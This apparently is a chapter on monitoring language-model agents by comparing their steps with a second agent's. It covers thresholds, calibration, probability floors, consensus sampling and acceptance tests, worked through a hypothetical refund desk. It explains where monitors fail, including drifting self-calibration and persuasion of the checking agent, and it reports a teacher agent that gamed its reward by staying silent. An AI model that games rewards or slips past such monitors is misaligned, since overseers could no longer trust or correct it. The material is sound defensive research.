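A comparator that measures the size of a difference needs a limit above which it raises an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe such a limit on the Airbus A310, where two separate programs controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give the wings extra lift at low speed. The programs ran on different microprocessors, and the system compared their outputs continuously. If the outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a preset delay.

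### Size and duration

A rule of this kind has two parts: how large the difference must be and how long it must last. Let $d_t$ be the difference at comparison $t$, $\theta$ the tolerance threshold, and $k$ the number of comparisons in a row that must exceed it. The alarm sounds if

$$\min(d_{t-k+1}, \dots, d_t) > \theta$$

The A310's delay presumably kept brief differences from triggering an alarm. Its two microprocessors were not synchronised, so one could respond to a command slightly before the other. If the flaps were moving at 2 degrees per second and one program was a tenth of a second behind, the outputs would differ by 0.2 degrees until the movement stopped. Raising either $\theta$ or $k$ reduces such false alarms, but more real faults go undetected or are detected later.

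A tolerance only makes sense for a quantity that can differ slightly. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways ran two programs side by side, and the signals turned red if the results differed. A signal is either red or green, so there is no small difference to tolerate. A tolerance on the numbers behind the decision doesn't help either, because two numbers within the tolerance can still fall on opposite sides of a threshold and lead to different decisions (the consistent comparison problem).

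Delaying an alarm until a second error confirms the first also works poorly for many of an agent's steps. An agent pays a refund in a single step, so the shop would lose money twice before the alarm. Duration matters more for errors that build up. An agent that overpays every customer by $9 stays within a $10 tolerance each time but costs the shop $9,000 over 1,000 refunds. A comparator can catch this by keeping a running total of overpayments minus underpayments. Harmless differences in both directions tend to cancel out, while steady overpayments keep adding to the total.

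### Arguing Machines

*Arguing Machines* (2017–2019) tested comparisons with and without an adjustable threshold. In the image experiment, which had no adjustable threshold, having a person review every disagreement cut the primary system's error rate from 8.0% to 2.8% under the lenient score, assuming the person was always right. Reviewing the same number of randomly chosen images would have cut it only to 6.2%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from using disagreement to choose the images.

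The car-steering experiment used a threshold. The primary system was the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, and the second was a neural network that Fridman and colleagues trained to steer from video of the road. Their data came from 420 hours of Autopilot driving in 16 cars. It included 6,500 disengagements, in which the driver took over or Autopilot gave up control. The comparator worked as follows:

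1. Limit each steering angle to 10 degrees either way and divide it by 10, which gives a number between −1 and 1.
2. Take the difference between the two systems 30 times a second and add up one second's worth.
3. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds 10.

Adding up the differences over time combines their size and duration in one number. If their signs are ignored, a steady difference of 10 degrees reaches the threshold in a third of a second, and a steady difference of 3.3 degrees reaches it in one second.

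According to the abstract, the method could "predict 90.4% of system disengagements", but that figure is 100% minus the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate, not a detection rate. The researchers measured both rates on one-second windows sampled evenly from the periods around disengagements and from other driving. The average was 9.6%, and the text doesn't give the two rates separately.

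On the road, disengagements are much rarer than in that sample. The six-second periods around them make up only about 2.6% of the 420 hours. If both error rates were 9.6%, about 80% of the time the alarm was on would be false alarms, and it would be on for nearly six minutes in every hour of uneventful driving. Real performance could be somewhat worse, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the lowest error on their test data. They also counted every disengagement as a case that a human could handle better, although drivers may take over for ordinary reasons such as leaving the motorway.

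### Two tolerances at the refund desk

At the refund desk, the simplest measure is the difference between the amounts the two agents refund. The table counts a hand-off as a $0 refund.

| Tolerance | R1: policy read first ($0 apart) | R2: no eligibility check ($0 apart) | R3: $100 refund ($15 apart) | R4: passed to a clerk ($85 apart) | False alarms | Missed harmful steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
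| $20 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Alarm | 1 | 2 |
| $10 | Silent | Silent | Alarm | Alarm | 1 | 1 |

The $10 tolerance catches the overpayment, but the $20 tolerance misses it. No tolerance on the amount can catch R2, because the amount is correct. No tolerance can accept R4 and still catch R3 either, because R4 is further from the second agent's refund. The desk still needs separate rules for eligibility checks and hand-offs.

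### Setting the threshold from benign pairs

An operator can choose the tolerance from past cases instead of guessing. The first step is to collect $n$ pairs of runs, one from each agent, in which reviewers approved what both agents did. For each pair, the operator records the largest difference at any point in the run, because a single large difference is enough to set off the alarm. If the operator will accept false alarms on a share $\alpha$ of benign pairs, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these recorded differences, where

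$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. This method is called conformal calibration. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a paper on robot monitors, explains why it works. If a new benign run comes from the same mix of cases as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 99 old pairs and $\alpha$ = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest difference. A new pair exceeds it only by ranking among the top five of 100, which has a probability of at most 5%.

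The method needs at least 19 pairs to guarantee a 5% rate and 99 to guarantee a 1% rate. With fewer pairs, $k$ is larger than $n$, so no recorded difference is high enough to guarantee the rate.

Suppose the refund desk's rules allow agents to add a $10 shipping credit in some cases and a $20 goodwill credit in others. Of 99 benign pairs, 90 have identical refunds, five differ by $10 and four differ by $20. If the operator accepts a false alarm rate of 5%, the tolerance is $10, which catches R3. Lowering the accepted rate to 1% raises the tolerance to $20, which misses R3.

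Hand-offs can distort this calculation. With the 10% hand-off rate used earlier, 18% of pairs contain one refund and one hand-off, so the 95th smallest difference would be the size of a whole refund. Almost no overpayment would then trigger the alarm. The operator should remove permitted hand-offs before calibrating and handle them with a separate rule.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of past cases the operator might have collected. With 99 pairs and a 5% target, the actual false-alarm rate will usually fall between about 2% and 10%, depending on which cases are in the set. A larger set narrows this range.

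The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble those used for calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates a monitor for a two-armed robot, warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operators' behaviour can break this assumption. At a refund desk, an update to either agent's model or a new returns policy could also break it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that the assumption holds only approximately when a robot attempts tasks that were not in the calibration set.

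Harmful runs in the calibration set can raise the threshold. Researchers often calibrate on successful runs, but a successful run can still break rules. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked 265 retail runs that τ²-bench had scored as successes against five rules and found violations in 21 (7.9%). In six of those, the agent sent a refund to the wrong place. If such runs also had the largest differences, a threshold at the 95th percentile would fall among them, and the alarm would not go off for some known violations.

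The guarantee does not limit how many harmful steps are missed. Huang and colleagues built a monitor that predicts from the early part of a run whether a language-model agent will fail. They calibrated it to a 10% false-alarm rate on four benchmarks, and its average detection rate ranged from 56.1% to 93.0%. Their monitor watches a single agent, but calibrating the false-alarm rate would not limit misses in a comparison between two agents either.

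Limiting misses requires examples of harm. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calibrates its threshold on examples of the events a monitor should detect, which limits how often the monitor misses one. *Failure Prediction and Classification* uses both successful and failed runs, and chooses a threshold only if one meets a limit on each kind of error. No threshold would qualify at the refund desk if the operator wanted to accept the $20 goodwill credits and also catch $15 overpayments. The operator would need a better measure, such as one that subtracts authorised credits before comparing the refunds.

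Some monitors keep adjusting their thresholds during use. They raise the threshold after each alarm and lower it slightly after each case without one, which keeps the overall alarm rate near its target. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that this also hides lasting changes. If every measured difference permanently increases by $\delta$, the monitor produces only about $\delta/\eta$ extra alarms, where $\eta$ sets the size of its adjustments. For example, if $\eta$ is $1.50 and the primary agent starts refunding every customer $15 too much, the operator would get about ten extra alarms. The alarm rate would then return to normal while the overpayments continued. If the overpayment instead grew by 1.5 cents per refund, the alarm rate would rise by only 1 percentage point, although the overpayment would reach $15 after 1,000 refunds.

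### When several plans are valid

Researchers who monitor robots also have to allow for several valid actions. A robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, so two good plans may be far apart. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, therefore compare whole sets of plans in a monitor called STAC:

1. Each time the robot plans its next movements, its control program generates many possible plans.
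2. STAC compares them with the plans from the previous round, over the period that both rounds cover.
3. It measures the distance between the two sets and adds it to a running total.
4. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs.

STAC compares one program with itself over time, so it detects erratic behaviour. In a simulated task in which robots closed boxes of unfamiliar sizes, it caught 99% of failures and falsely flagged 7% of successes. A version that didn't compare the full sets of plans falsely flagged 73% of successes. But in tests where the robots mostly failed by sticking to a bad plan, STAC caught only 44% of failures. Adding a model that watched video of the robots raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. A second, independently built agent might also help catch such failures if it doesn't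 make the same mistake.

Later results were less favourable. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) found that STAC caught fewer than half of the failures in three tasks that have many valid actions. In one of them, PushT, a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Agia and colleagues had reported a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) above 90% on PushT, but a monitor that catches fewer than half of the failures can't score above 75%. The later paper's own score, which measures how spread out the possible plans are, caught 76% to 99% of failures in the three tasks. The two teams' setups may have differed, so operators should test any such measure on their own agents.

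Two language-model agents could be compared in a similar way by running each several times, but this takes many samples. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) used 32 or 128 plans at each step when it tested STAC. STAC can use a distance called maximum mean discrepancy. If two sequences of steps count only as the same or different, the square of this distance is twice the extra disagreement, which is the disagreement between the two agents minus the average disagreement between runs of the same agent. For the two agents that read the policy first in 50% and 30% of runs, the extra disagreement was 4 percentage points, so the squared distance is only 0.08.

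However, rare errors barely affect the result. If the primary agent overpaid by $15 in 2% of runs and otherwise matched the second agent exactly, the result would be 0.0008, a hundredth of the figure for the harmless difference in order. Comparing distributions can show that an agent's general behaviour has changed, but an alarm meant to stop a particular refund has to check that refund.

### The same rule on different tasks

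A threshold that works well on one set of tasks can fail completely on another. Agia and colleagues also tested monitors that measured how much the robot's situation differed from those in earlier successful runs. When the boxes had familiar sizes, these monitors raised no alarm on 95% to 98% of successful runs. When the sizes changed, the monitors flagged every successful run at the same thresholds.

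*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor for language-model agents on several kinds of task. The monitor uses past runs to map which kinds of step follow which, then tracks each new run on that map. It raises an alarm if the agent loops too much between the same kinds of step or stays on one kind for at least five steps in a row. The paper sets the looping threshold separately for each dataset, as a percentile of that dataset's past runs. SWE-agent and SWE-smith are collections of programming runs, and the other two datasets come from τ²-bench. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

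| Dataset | Runs that failed | Flagged runs that failed (precision) | Failed runs flagged (recall) | Precision divided by failure rate | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 84% | 85.9% | 95.5% | 1.02 | 84% |
| Airline | 60% | 76.0% | 79.2% | 1.27 | 37% |
| Retail | 33% | 31.0% | 60.0% | 0.95 | 65% |
| SWE-smith | 16% | 16.0% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |

The 85.9% precision on SWE-agent is only slightly higher than the failure rate of 84.3%, which is the precision that flagging every run would have given. On the retail tasks, the flagged runs were slightly less likely to have failed than a run chosen at random. Only the airline result is clearly better than chance.

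More looping is associated with failure on some tasks and with success on others. Failed SWE-agent runs averaged 54.8 loops, against 25.3 for successful ones. But on WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, successful runs looped more than failed ones (9.9 against 6.4), possibly because finding the right page takes some exploration. Where successful runs loop more, changing the threshold can't make a high loop count a useful sign of failure.

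A stricter threshold made the SWE-agent alarms informative. With the looping threshold at 0.957 and no other rule, every flagged run had failed, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures. At 0.750, it caught 85.2% of failures with a precision of 86.4%. The monitor doesn't compare two agents, but an operator who does should also check precision against the failure rate.

### Small differences that add up

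Two actions can each be within tolerance of a third but not of each other, which can't happen when actions must match exactly. Suppose the tolerance is $10 and three agents refund $85, $93 and $100. The $93 refund is within $10 of each of the others, but those two are $15 apart.

This matters if the second agent makes mistakes. If the correct refund is $85, the second agent proposes $93 and the primary agent proposes $100, the two agents are only $7 apart, so no alarm sounds even though the primary agent is off by $15. In general, if the second agent can be wrong by up to $e$ and the tolerance is $\theta$, the primary agent can be wrong by up to $\theta + e$ without raising an alarm.

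Errors can also build up across software updates. An operator might approve each new version of an agent because its refunds stay within $10 of the previous version's. A typical refund could then rise from $85 to $93 to $100 over two updates that both pass the test. Comparing every version with the same set of correct refunds prevents this.

A tolerance also makes it impossible to sort runs into clear groups, which semantic entropy depends on. The $93 refund is within tolerance of both of the others, but they are not within tolerance of each other, so the number of groups would depend on which refund the software processed first.

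### Stricter limits for more harmful steps

An operator can use more than one threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* sets a different threshold for each moment of a robot's run, based on how the scores of successful runs varied at that moment. The threshold could also depend on how much damage a step would do and whether anyone could undo it.

Let $p$ be the probability that a step is harmful, given the size of the difference, $H$ the loss if it goes through, and $C$ the cost of having a person check it. Raising an alarm is worthwhile if

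$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

A $2 check is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 13% if an error would cost $15, or above 0.13% if it would cost $1,500. If the shop can undo a step, the cost of an error, $H$, is only the cost of correcting it. The tolerance can therefore be wide for a badly worded internal note, while a card refund might have to match to the cent. Before an agent permanently deletes a customer's account, the shop might require a person's approval even if the two agents agree.

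Irreversible steps may be too rare to provide many benign pairs for calibration. With only ten pairs, the lowest false-alarm rate an operator can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%. A stricter tolerance requires fewer pairs because it accepts more false alarms. A 20% rate requires only four, although the actual rate could then be far from 20%. With fewer than four pairs, the operator can set the limit from the desk's written rules.

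The right threshold also depends on what happens when the alarm sounds. Cho and colleagues suggest their looser setting, which raises more alarms, for alerting a person, and their strictest setting if the software will automatically reset the agent, since a false alarm would then throw away good work. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes CORA, a system that calibrates when an agent should carry out an action on a screen and when it should hold back. Holding back a refund does little harm beyond a delay. The A310's computers could disconnect safely because backup procedures allowed the aircraft to keep flying and land. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a shop's customer records could leave them in a worse state than if it had finished, and the operator should include that damage when weighing the harm an alarm can do.

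## Should the second agent be asked what it would do, or whether it accepts the step?

Matching, state comparison, equivalence judges and tolerances all start from the step the second agent would take itself. When many steps are good, an operator learns little from that step about whether a different one is wrong. The operator can instead ask how likely the second agent would be to take the primary agent's step, how much worse it rates that step than its own, or whether the rules allow it.

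### Five good routes

Suppose the refund desk has five equally good ways to verify a customer: a code by email, a code by text, a phone call, a security question or an account login. If each agent picks one at random, they differ in

$$1 - 5 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^2 = 80\%$$

of cases, although neither has done anything wrong. With $n$ equally good routes, the figure is $1 - 1/n$. If a task contains three such five-way choices, two good runs match completely only 0.8% of the time.

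Running the second agent more times reduces false alarms slowly. If the alarm sounds only when none of $m$ runs matches the primary agent's choice, the false-alarm rate is $0.8^m$, so it takes 14 runs to bring it below 5%.

The false alarms also make the real ones hard to find. Suppose the primary agent skips verification in 5% of cases and otherwise chooses evenly among the five routes, while the second agent would skip it once in a million cases. The two agents now differ 81% of the time, and only about 6% of the alarms concern a skipped verification.

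### A floor on probability

A probability floor uses more of what the second agent can offer. Let $\pi_S(a \mid h)$ be the probability that the second agent would take step $a$ after history $h$. The alarm sounds if

$$\pi_S(a_t \mid h_t) < f$$

where $f$ is the floor. With a floor of 1%, none of the five routes raises an alarm, because each has a probability of 20%. Skipping verification always does.

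This differs from measuring how far apart the two agents' habits are. Two common measures of that distance are total variation and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |\pi_P(a) - \pi_S(a)|$$

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_a \pi_P(a)\log_2\frac{\pi_P(a)}{\pi_S(a)}$$

Here $\pi_P$ is the primary agent's distribution. The table applies these measures to three versions of the primary agent, with the second agent unchanged.

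| Primary agent | Single choices differ | Total variation | KL divergence | Steps below a 1% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all five routes equally | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Always sends a code by email | 80% | 0.80 | 2.32 bits | 0% |
| Skips verification in 5% of cases | 81% | 0.05 | 0.71 bits | 5% |

The skipped verification adds little to total variation. It adds more to KL divergence, because the logarithm grows as the second agent's probability of taking the step shrinks, and KL becomes infinite if the second agent would never take it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prefer KL for this reason in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They study agents that maximise a flawed reward while staying close to a trusted policy (a way of choosing steps). They prove that under a limit on total variation, the only steps that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward.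 Limiting KL instead rules out any step that the trusted policy never takes.

But both distances rank the agent that always sends an email as further from the second agent than the agent that skips verification is, and only the floor identifies the step that needs attention.

A fixed floor can exclude good options when there are many of them. If there were 200 equally good routes, each would have a probability of 0.5% and fall below a 1% floor. The operator can avoid this by dividing the step's probability by that of the second agent's most likely step. Equally good routes then score 1, however many there are.

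### Wording and meaning

If the operator can see the second agent's internal probabilities, getting $\pi_S$ takes little computation, because the second agent only has to read the proposed step. A language model gives a probability to each successive piece of text, and the software multiplies these probabilities.

Measuring the probability that the second agent would produce exactly the same step works for a short tool call but not for a message. If the agent gives each word of a 20-word message a 50% chance, the exact message has a probability of about one in a million, even if the agent was certain to convey the same meaning. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives the example of two models that favour different punctuation. Over a long text, these small preferences can leave the models with almost no outputs in common. The paper adds that a good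 model tends to continue in the style a text began with, so the gap need not grow with every sentence.

The comparator should therefore add up the probabilities of all wordings that amount to the same step. Listing them all is impossible, so the practical method is to run the second agent many times, group the results by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and count the results in each group. An equivalence judge can do the grouping, though its mistakes will affect the probabilities. Steps that differ in amount must also go in separate groups, or a $100 refund will be assigned the probability of an $85 one.

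Counting takes many runs when the floor is low. To show with 95% confidence that a step's probability is below 1%, the operator needs 299 runs in which the step never appears. Agents that write out their reasoning before acting need repeated runs even for short tool calls, because the probability of the call depends on the reasoning before it.

### Rare but valid steps

Even a perfectly measured probability can't distinguish a harmful step from one that is good but rare, such as a hand-off to a clerk.

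Research on faster text generation has run into the same difficulty. In speculative decoding, a small language model drafts several tokens (pieces of text) and a large one checks them. The large model always accepts a token if it assigns that token at least as much probability as the small model did, and otherwise accepts it only some of the time. In *Judge Decoding*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2025) tested how well this kind of check recognises good text. They had Llama 405B check answers written by GPT-4o, a much stronger drafter than usual, and accept only tokens it would have chosen itself. Llama accepted about two tokens on average before the first rejection, and it also rejected many tokens in human-written Wikipedia summaries.

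Bachmann and colleagues then changed the question from whether the large model would have written a token to whether the token was correct. They collected 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, marked the mistakes by hand, and trained a small add-on to recognise them. With an 8-billion-parameter model drafting, the system ran nine times as fast as Llama 405B alone, and they report that it kept the larger model's quality on a range of benchmarks. The result concerns single tokens, but the same choice between the two questions arises at the refund desk.

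A low probability can still be a reason to look more closely. The operator could separately check every step below the floor against the desk's rules, and raise an alarm only if the step fails. A rare hand-off that passes would then use a little computation but no one's time. This allows a higher floor, which helps catch harmful steps that aren't especially rare.

### The lowest of several probabilities

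A second agent that learned from examples can give too much probability to a bad step, particularly in an unfamiliar situation, where its examples don't show whether an expert would take the step or avoid it.

Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this with a language model that played a teacher. Its reward was how positive a simulated student's replies sounded, and a KL limit kept it close to an ordinary predictive model. The agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The tighter of the two limits allowed behaviour that the predictive model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent like this, so the predictive model must have made silence too likely.

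Consulting several models and using the lowest probability is one remedy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use this rule for a program that imitates an expert:

$$\pi_{\min}(a \mid h) = \min_{m \in M(h)} m(a \mid h)$$

$M(h)$ is the set of models of the expert that the program keeps. The program ranks its candidate models by weight, which is each model's probability given what the expert has done so far. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. If four models have weights of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and $\alpha$ is 5%, the program keeps the first three.

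The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the program uses the remainder as its chance of asking the expert to act. Suppose three models each give a different verification route 60% and the other four routes 10% each. The lowest probability for each of the five routes is 10%, which adds up to 50%. The program therefore acts alone half the time and asks the expert to act the other half, even though every route is good.

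The guarantee is that the program never gives a step more probability than the expert would, as long as the model that matches the expert stays in the set. The chance that it ever drops out is at most $\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight. Asking also becomes rarer over time. Three assumptions support these results:

- One of the candidate models matches the expert exactly, which the paper concedes is often unrealistic.
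- $\alpha$ is well below $w$, although nobody knows $w$ in advance.
- For the results about events in the world, the surroundings react in the same way whether the program or the expert acts.

A toy test shows how cautious the rule is. The program imitated a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million candidate models. At one point the expert would have made a certain choice 22% of the time, and the lowest probability any model gave that choice was 11%. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, the program asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left. The proved limit on how often the program asks is much too loose for planning, since for this example it has 51 digits if all the models start with equal weight.

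An operator could use the same rule by taking the minimum over several second agents. The probabilities below are invented to show what might happen at the refund desk. Agent C has no hand-off tool.

| Agent | R1: policy read first | R2: no eligibility check | R3: $100 refund | R4: passed to a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 3% | 0.5% | 2% |
| B | 45% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8% |
| C | 20% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
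| Minimum | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

If the operator uses only agent A, no floor can flag R2 and still accept R4, because agent A is more likely to take R2, the harmful step. A 1% floor on the minimum across agents flags R2, but it also flags R4 because agent C can't hand cases over. Adding an agent can lower the minimum but never raise it, so with the same floor it can reduce misses but not false alarms.

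The formal guarantee doesn't apply to this arrangement because separately built agents are not candidate models of one expert. Cohen and colleagues (2024) are also wary of relying on a group of models when a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues use several models' probabilities to choose an output instead of checking one. Their method, consensus sampling, takes $k$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without needing to know which. It works as follows:

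1. Pick one of the models at random and have it propose an output.
2. Find the probability that each model gives to this output.
3. Divide the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities by the average of all $k$. Accept the output with this probability.
4. After a rejection, start again. After $R$ rejections, abstain.

Suppose two safe agents choose evenly among the five verification routes and a third always skips verification, so $k$ is 3 and $s$ is 2. The three agents choose any given verification route with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 0. The two smallest average 10% and all three average 13.3%, so the method accepts the route 75% of the time, the ratio of the two averages. The probabilities of skipping verification are 0, 0 and 100%. The two smallest average 0, so the method always rejects skipping.

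Each round therefore produces a good route half the time, and the method abstains after four rounds in about 6% of cases. A majority vote on single choices would do much worse, because the two safe agents pick the same route only 20% of the time.

The general results are

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe output}) \le R \times (\text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest models})$$

$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = (1 - Z)^R$$

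where $Z$ is the chance that a single round accepts an output. The limit on risk holds for any definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to write one down. If the safe agents each skip verification once in a million cases, four rounds allow at most four skips in a million.

The limit applies to each output separately, so the risk over 1,000 steps could be 1,000 times as high. The limit also gives little protection if the "safe" models share a fault. Kalai and colleagues note that the same prompt can sometimes trick many models into misbehaving.

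The method is useful only if the safe models overlap. When $s$ is 1 and there are two models, $Z$ is 1 minus the total variation distance between them, so the method always abstains if they have no outputs in common. Overlap is more likely for short, constrained outputs than for long texts, which suggests that the method suits tool calls better than messages.

The published test on real models avoided this difficulty. For each of 30 prompts, two sources generated ordinary images and a third hid a fictitious card number in its image. Choosing a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. However, the two ordinary sources were the same model, so the test shows little about separately built agents. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could also be as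 high as 12%.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that the method abstains too often and proposes a version that never abstains, because it returns one of the rejected outputs after the last rejection. That may suit a chatbot that has to answer, but in supervision an abstention is the signal to call a person. The change can also let harm through. In the example above, all three rounds fail 12.5% of the time, and the proposed rule then usually picks the output that skips verification, because one agent was certain of it. The rule would skip verification in more than 9% of all cases, while ordinary consensus sampling would never do so.

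### How much worse is the step?

The second agent can also estimate how well things will turn out after each step. Let $Q_S(h, a)$ be its estimate of the value of taking step $a$ and then continuing sensibly. The alarm sounds if the second agent rates the primary agent's step clearly worse than its own:

$$Q_S(h_t, b_t) - Q_S(h_t, a_t) > \delta$$

Five equally good routes have equal values, so none of them raises an alarm. A rare step with a good expected result doesn't raise one either.

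Suppose the refund desk measures value in dollars. R1 costs nothing extra, R3 costs $15, and R4 costs $4 of a clerk's time. If 3% of returns are ineligible, R2 costs an average of $2.55 (3% of $85). With $\delta$ at $5, the alarm catches R3 and accepts R4 but misses R2. With $\delta$ at $2, it catches R2 but also wrongly flags R4. To get all four cases right, the operator has to put a price on breaking the rule itself, such as $50 for any refund without an eligibility check.

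Some training methods reward an agent for good results but subtract a penalty for straying from a reference policy. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) shows that, in this setting, an agent's value gap (the value it loses compared with the best possible policy) equals the penalty's weight times the total KL divergence between the agent's choices and that best policy's.

This doesn't make KL a substitute for a value gap at the refund desk, because the formula counts the penalty as part of the value. If the best policy used all five routes equally, an agent that always emailed a code would serve customers just as well and lose value only through the penalty for its lack of variety. The identity also compares the agent with the best policy, and a second agent may be far from the best policy.

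A more serious weakness of value estimates is that both agents may make the same error. In the teacher experiment, a second agent that used the same sentiment score would also have rated silence as a good strategy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns that models trained to rate responses may overrate unusual ones, and proposes training the rating model further so that it errs on the low side. Policies that maximised these pessimistic ratings did better without the usual KL limit than with it, which suggests that the ratings had become harder to exploit.

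Pessimistic estimates can bring back the false alarm on a rare hand-off, because they give a low rating to anything unusual. An operator can reduce shared errors more directly by basing the estimates on what happened in past cases, such as whether a refund was later reversed, and by keeping firm rules separate from the estimates.

### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test checks whether a result is permissible and doesn't require a preferred one. Checking a result can be much easier than finding one, and the test still works when several results are correct. For example, a program that checks a proposed square root of 4 by squaring it will accept both 2 and −2.

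Engineers have combined such tests with separately written programs in several ways. A recovery block runs one program, tests its output, and runs a backup if the output fails. Acceptance voting runs all the programs, discards every output that fails the test, and holds a vote among the rest. A test can reject a correct output, which corresponds to a false alarm, or accept a wrong one, which corresponds to missing a harmful step.

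The quality of the test can matter more than the vote. Vouk and McAllister tried acceptance voting on groups of three programs, with a test that was right about 87% of the time. In an unreliable group, the programs reached a majority on only 209 of 500 inputs, while acceptance voting was right on 432. In a more reliable group, majority voting was right on 484 inputs and acceptance voting on only 434. Both acceptance voting results are close to 435, the number expected from the test's reliability alone.

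Their test was another of the 20 programs, so it presumably accepted an output only when that output matched its own. Accepting outputs this way amounts to comparing choices. A second agent that accepts only the steps it would have taken has the same limitation, whichever question the operator asks.

*The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall, 1990) studied self-checks, which are tests that can inspect a program's internal state as it runs. Twenty-four programmers each wrote checks from the specification of an aerospace program, then added checks to an existing version of it.

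The checks exposed faults that voting among 28 versions had missed across a million random inputs, apparently because voting compares only the final results.

But the programmers differed greatly in how well they wrote checks. Some checks were in the wrong place to detect an error, and many reported errors that didn't exist. Checks based on the specification alone performed worse than those based on both the specification and the code. So an acceptance test can find faults that a comparison of results misses, but it can also raise false alarms.

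At the refund desk, the acceptance test would check that the customer is verified, that a successful eligibility check came before any refund, that the amount is the one authorised, and that the rules permit the action. Ordinary code can do most of this from the records. The second agent is more useful for judgements such as whether a message to the customer is true. The table uses the invented probabilities and costs above and assumes that the acceptance test makes no mistakes.

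| Method | R1: policy read first | R2: no eligibility check | R3: $100 refund | R4: passed to a clerk | False alarms | Missed harmful steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare single choices | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | 2 | 0 |
| 1% floor, agent A | Silent | Silent | Alarm | Silent | 0 | 1 |
| 5% floor, agent A | Silent | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | 1 | 0 |
| 1% floor, minimum of three agents | Silent | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | 1 | 0 |
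| Value gap above $5 | Silent | Silent | Alarm | Silent | 0 | 1 |
| Acceptance test | Silent | Alarm | Alarm | Silent | 0 | 0 |
| 5% floor, then acceptance test | Silent | Alarm | Alarm | Silent | 0 | 0 |

### Talking the second agent into a step

If the second agent is asked whether it accepts the primary agent's step, and sees a confident explanation for it, it may simply go along. Asking the second agent what it would do before showing it the step prevents this.

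A model that is shown a mistake doesn't always accept it. When Bachmann and colleagues made Llama 405B begin an answer by naming Berlin as the capital of France, the model then corrected itself. But that error is obvious, and a plausible reason for waiving a restocking fee would be harder to reject.

An operator could test how firm the second agent's agreement is by giving it an argument against each step it has accepted and seeing whether it changes its mind. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) used a similar test on groups of language models that had reached a consensus on medical questions. When the groups were shown counter-evidence, a wrong consensus changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases and a correct one in 3.3% to 5.5%.

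This would be a weak way to detect errors on its own. At least 73% of the wrong agreements did not change after the counter-evidence. If one in ten agreements were wrong, and 20% of the wrong ones and 4% of the correct ones changed, only about a third of the changed agreements would have been wrong.

An easier safeguard is to ask both questions in order. The second agent can first propose its own step without seeing the primary agent's. It then sees the primary agent's step and the records, but not the primary agent's reasoning, and has to name the rule that permits the step and the record that shows the rule's conditions are met. For R2, it would have to cite an eligibility check that doesn't exist, and ordinary code can confirm that the record is missing.

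## At what point in a task should the comparison be made?

Two agents that start the same task soon end up in different situations. In R1, the primary agent reads the refund policy at its second step, while the second agent looks up the order. At the third step, the primary agent still needs the order and the second agent still needs the policy, so their actions differ again. Neither has made a mistake, but they chose their third steps with different information.

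A comparator that pairs steps by number counts both differences. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) pairs steps this way to measure how much an agent's runs vary. Two steps score 0 if each entails the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The measure adds up these scores, giving later steps less weight. An agent that books a hotel and then a flight would be scored as diverging from one that books the flight first, even if both customers get the same trip. That may be acceptable for training an agent to be more consistent, which is the paper's aim, but an alarm based on this measure would go off falsely.

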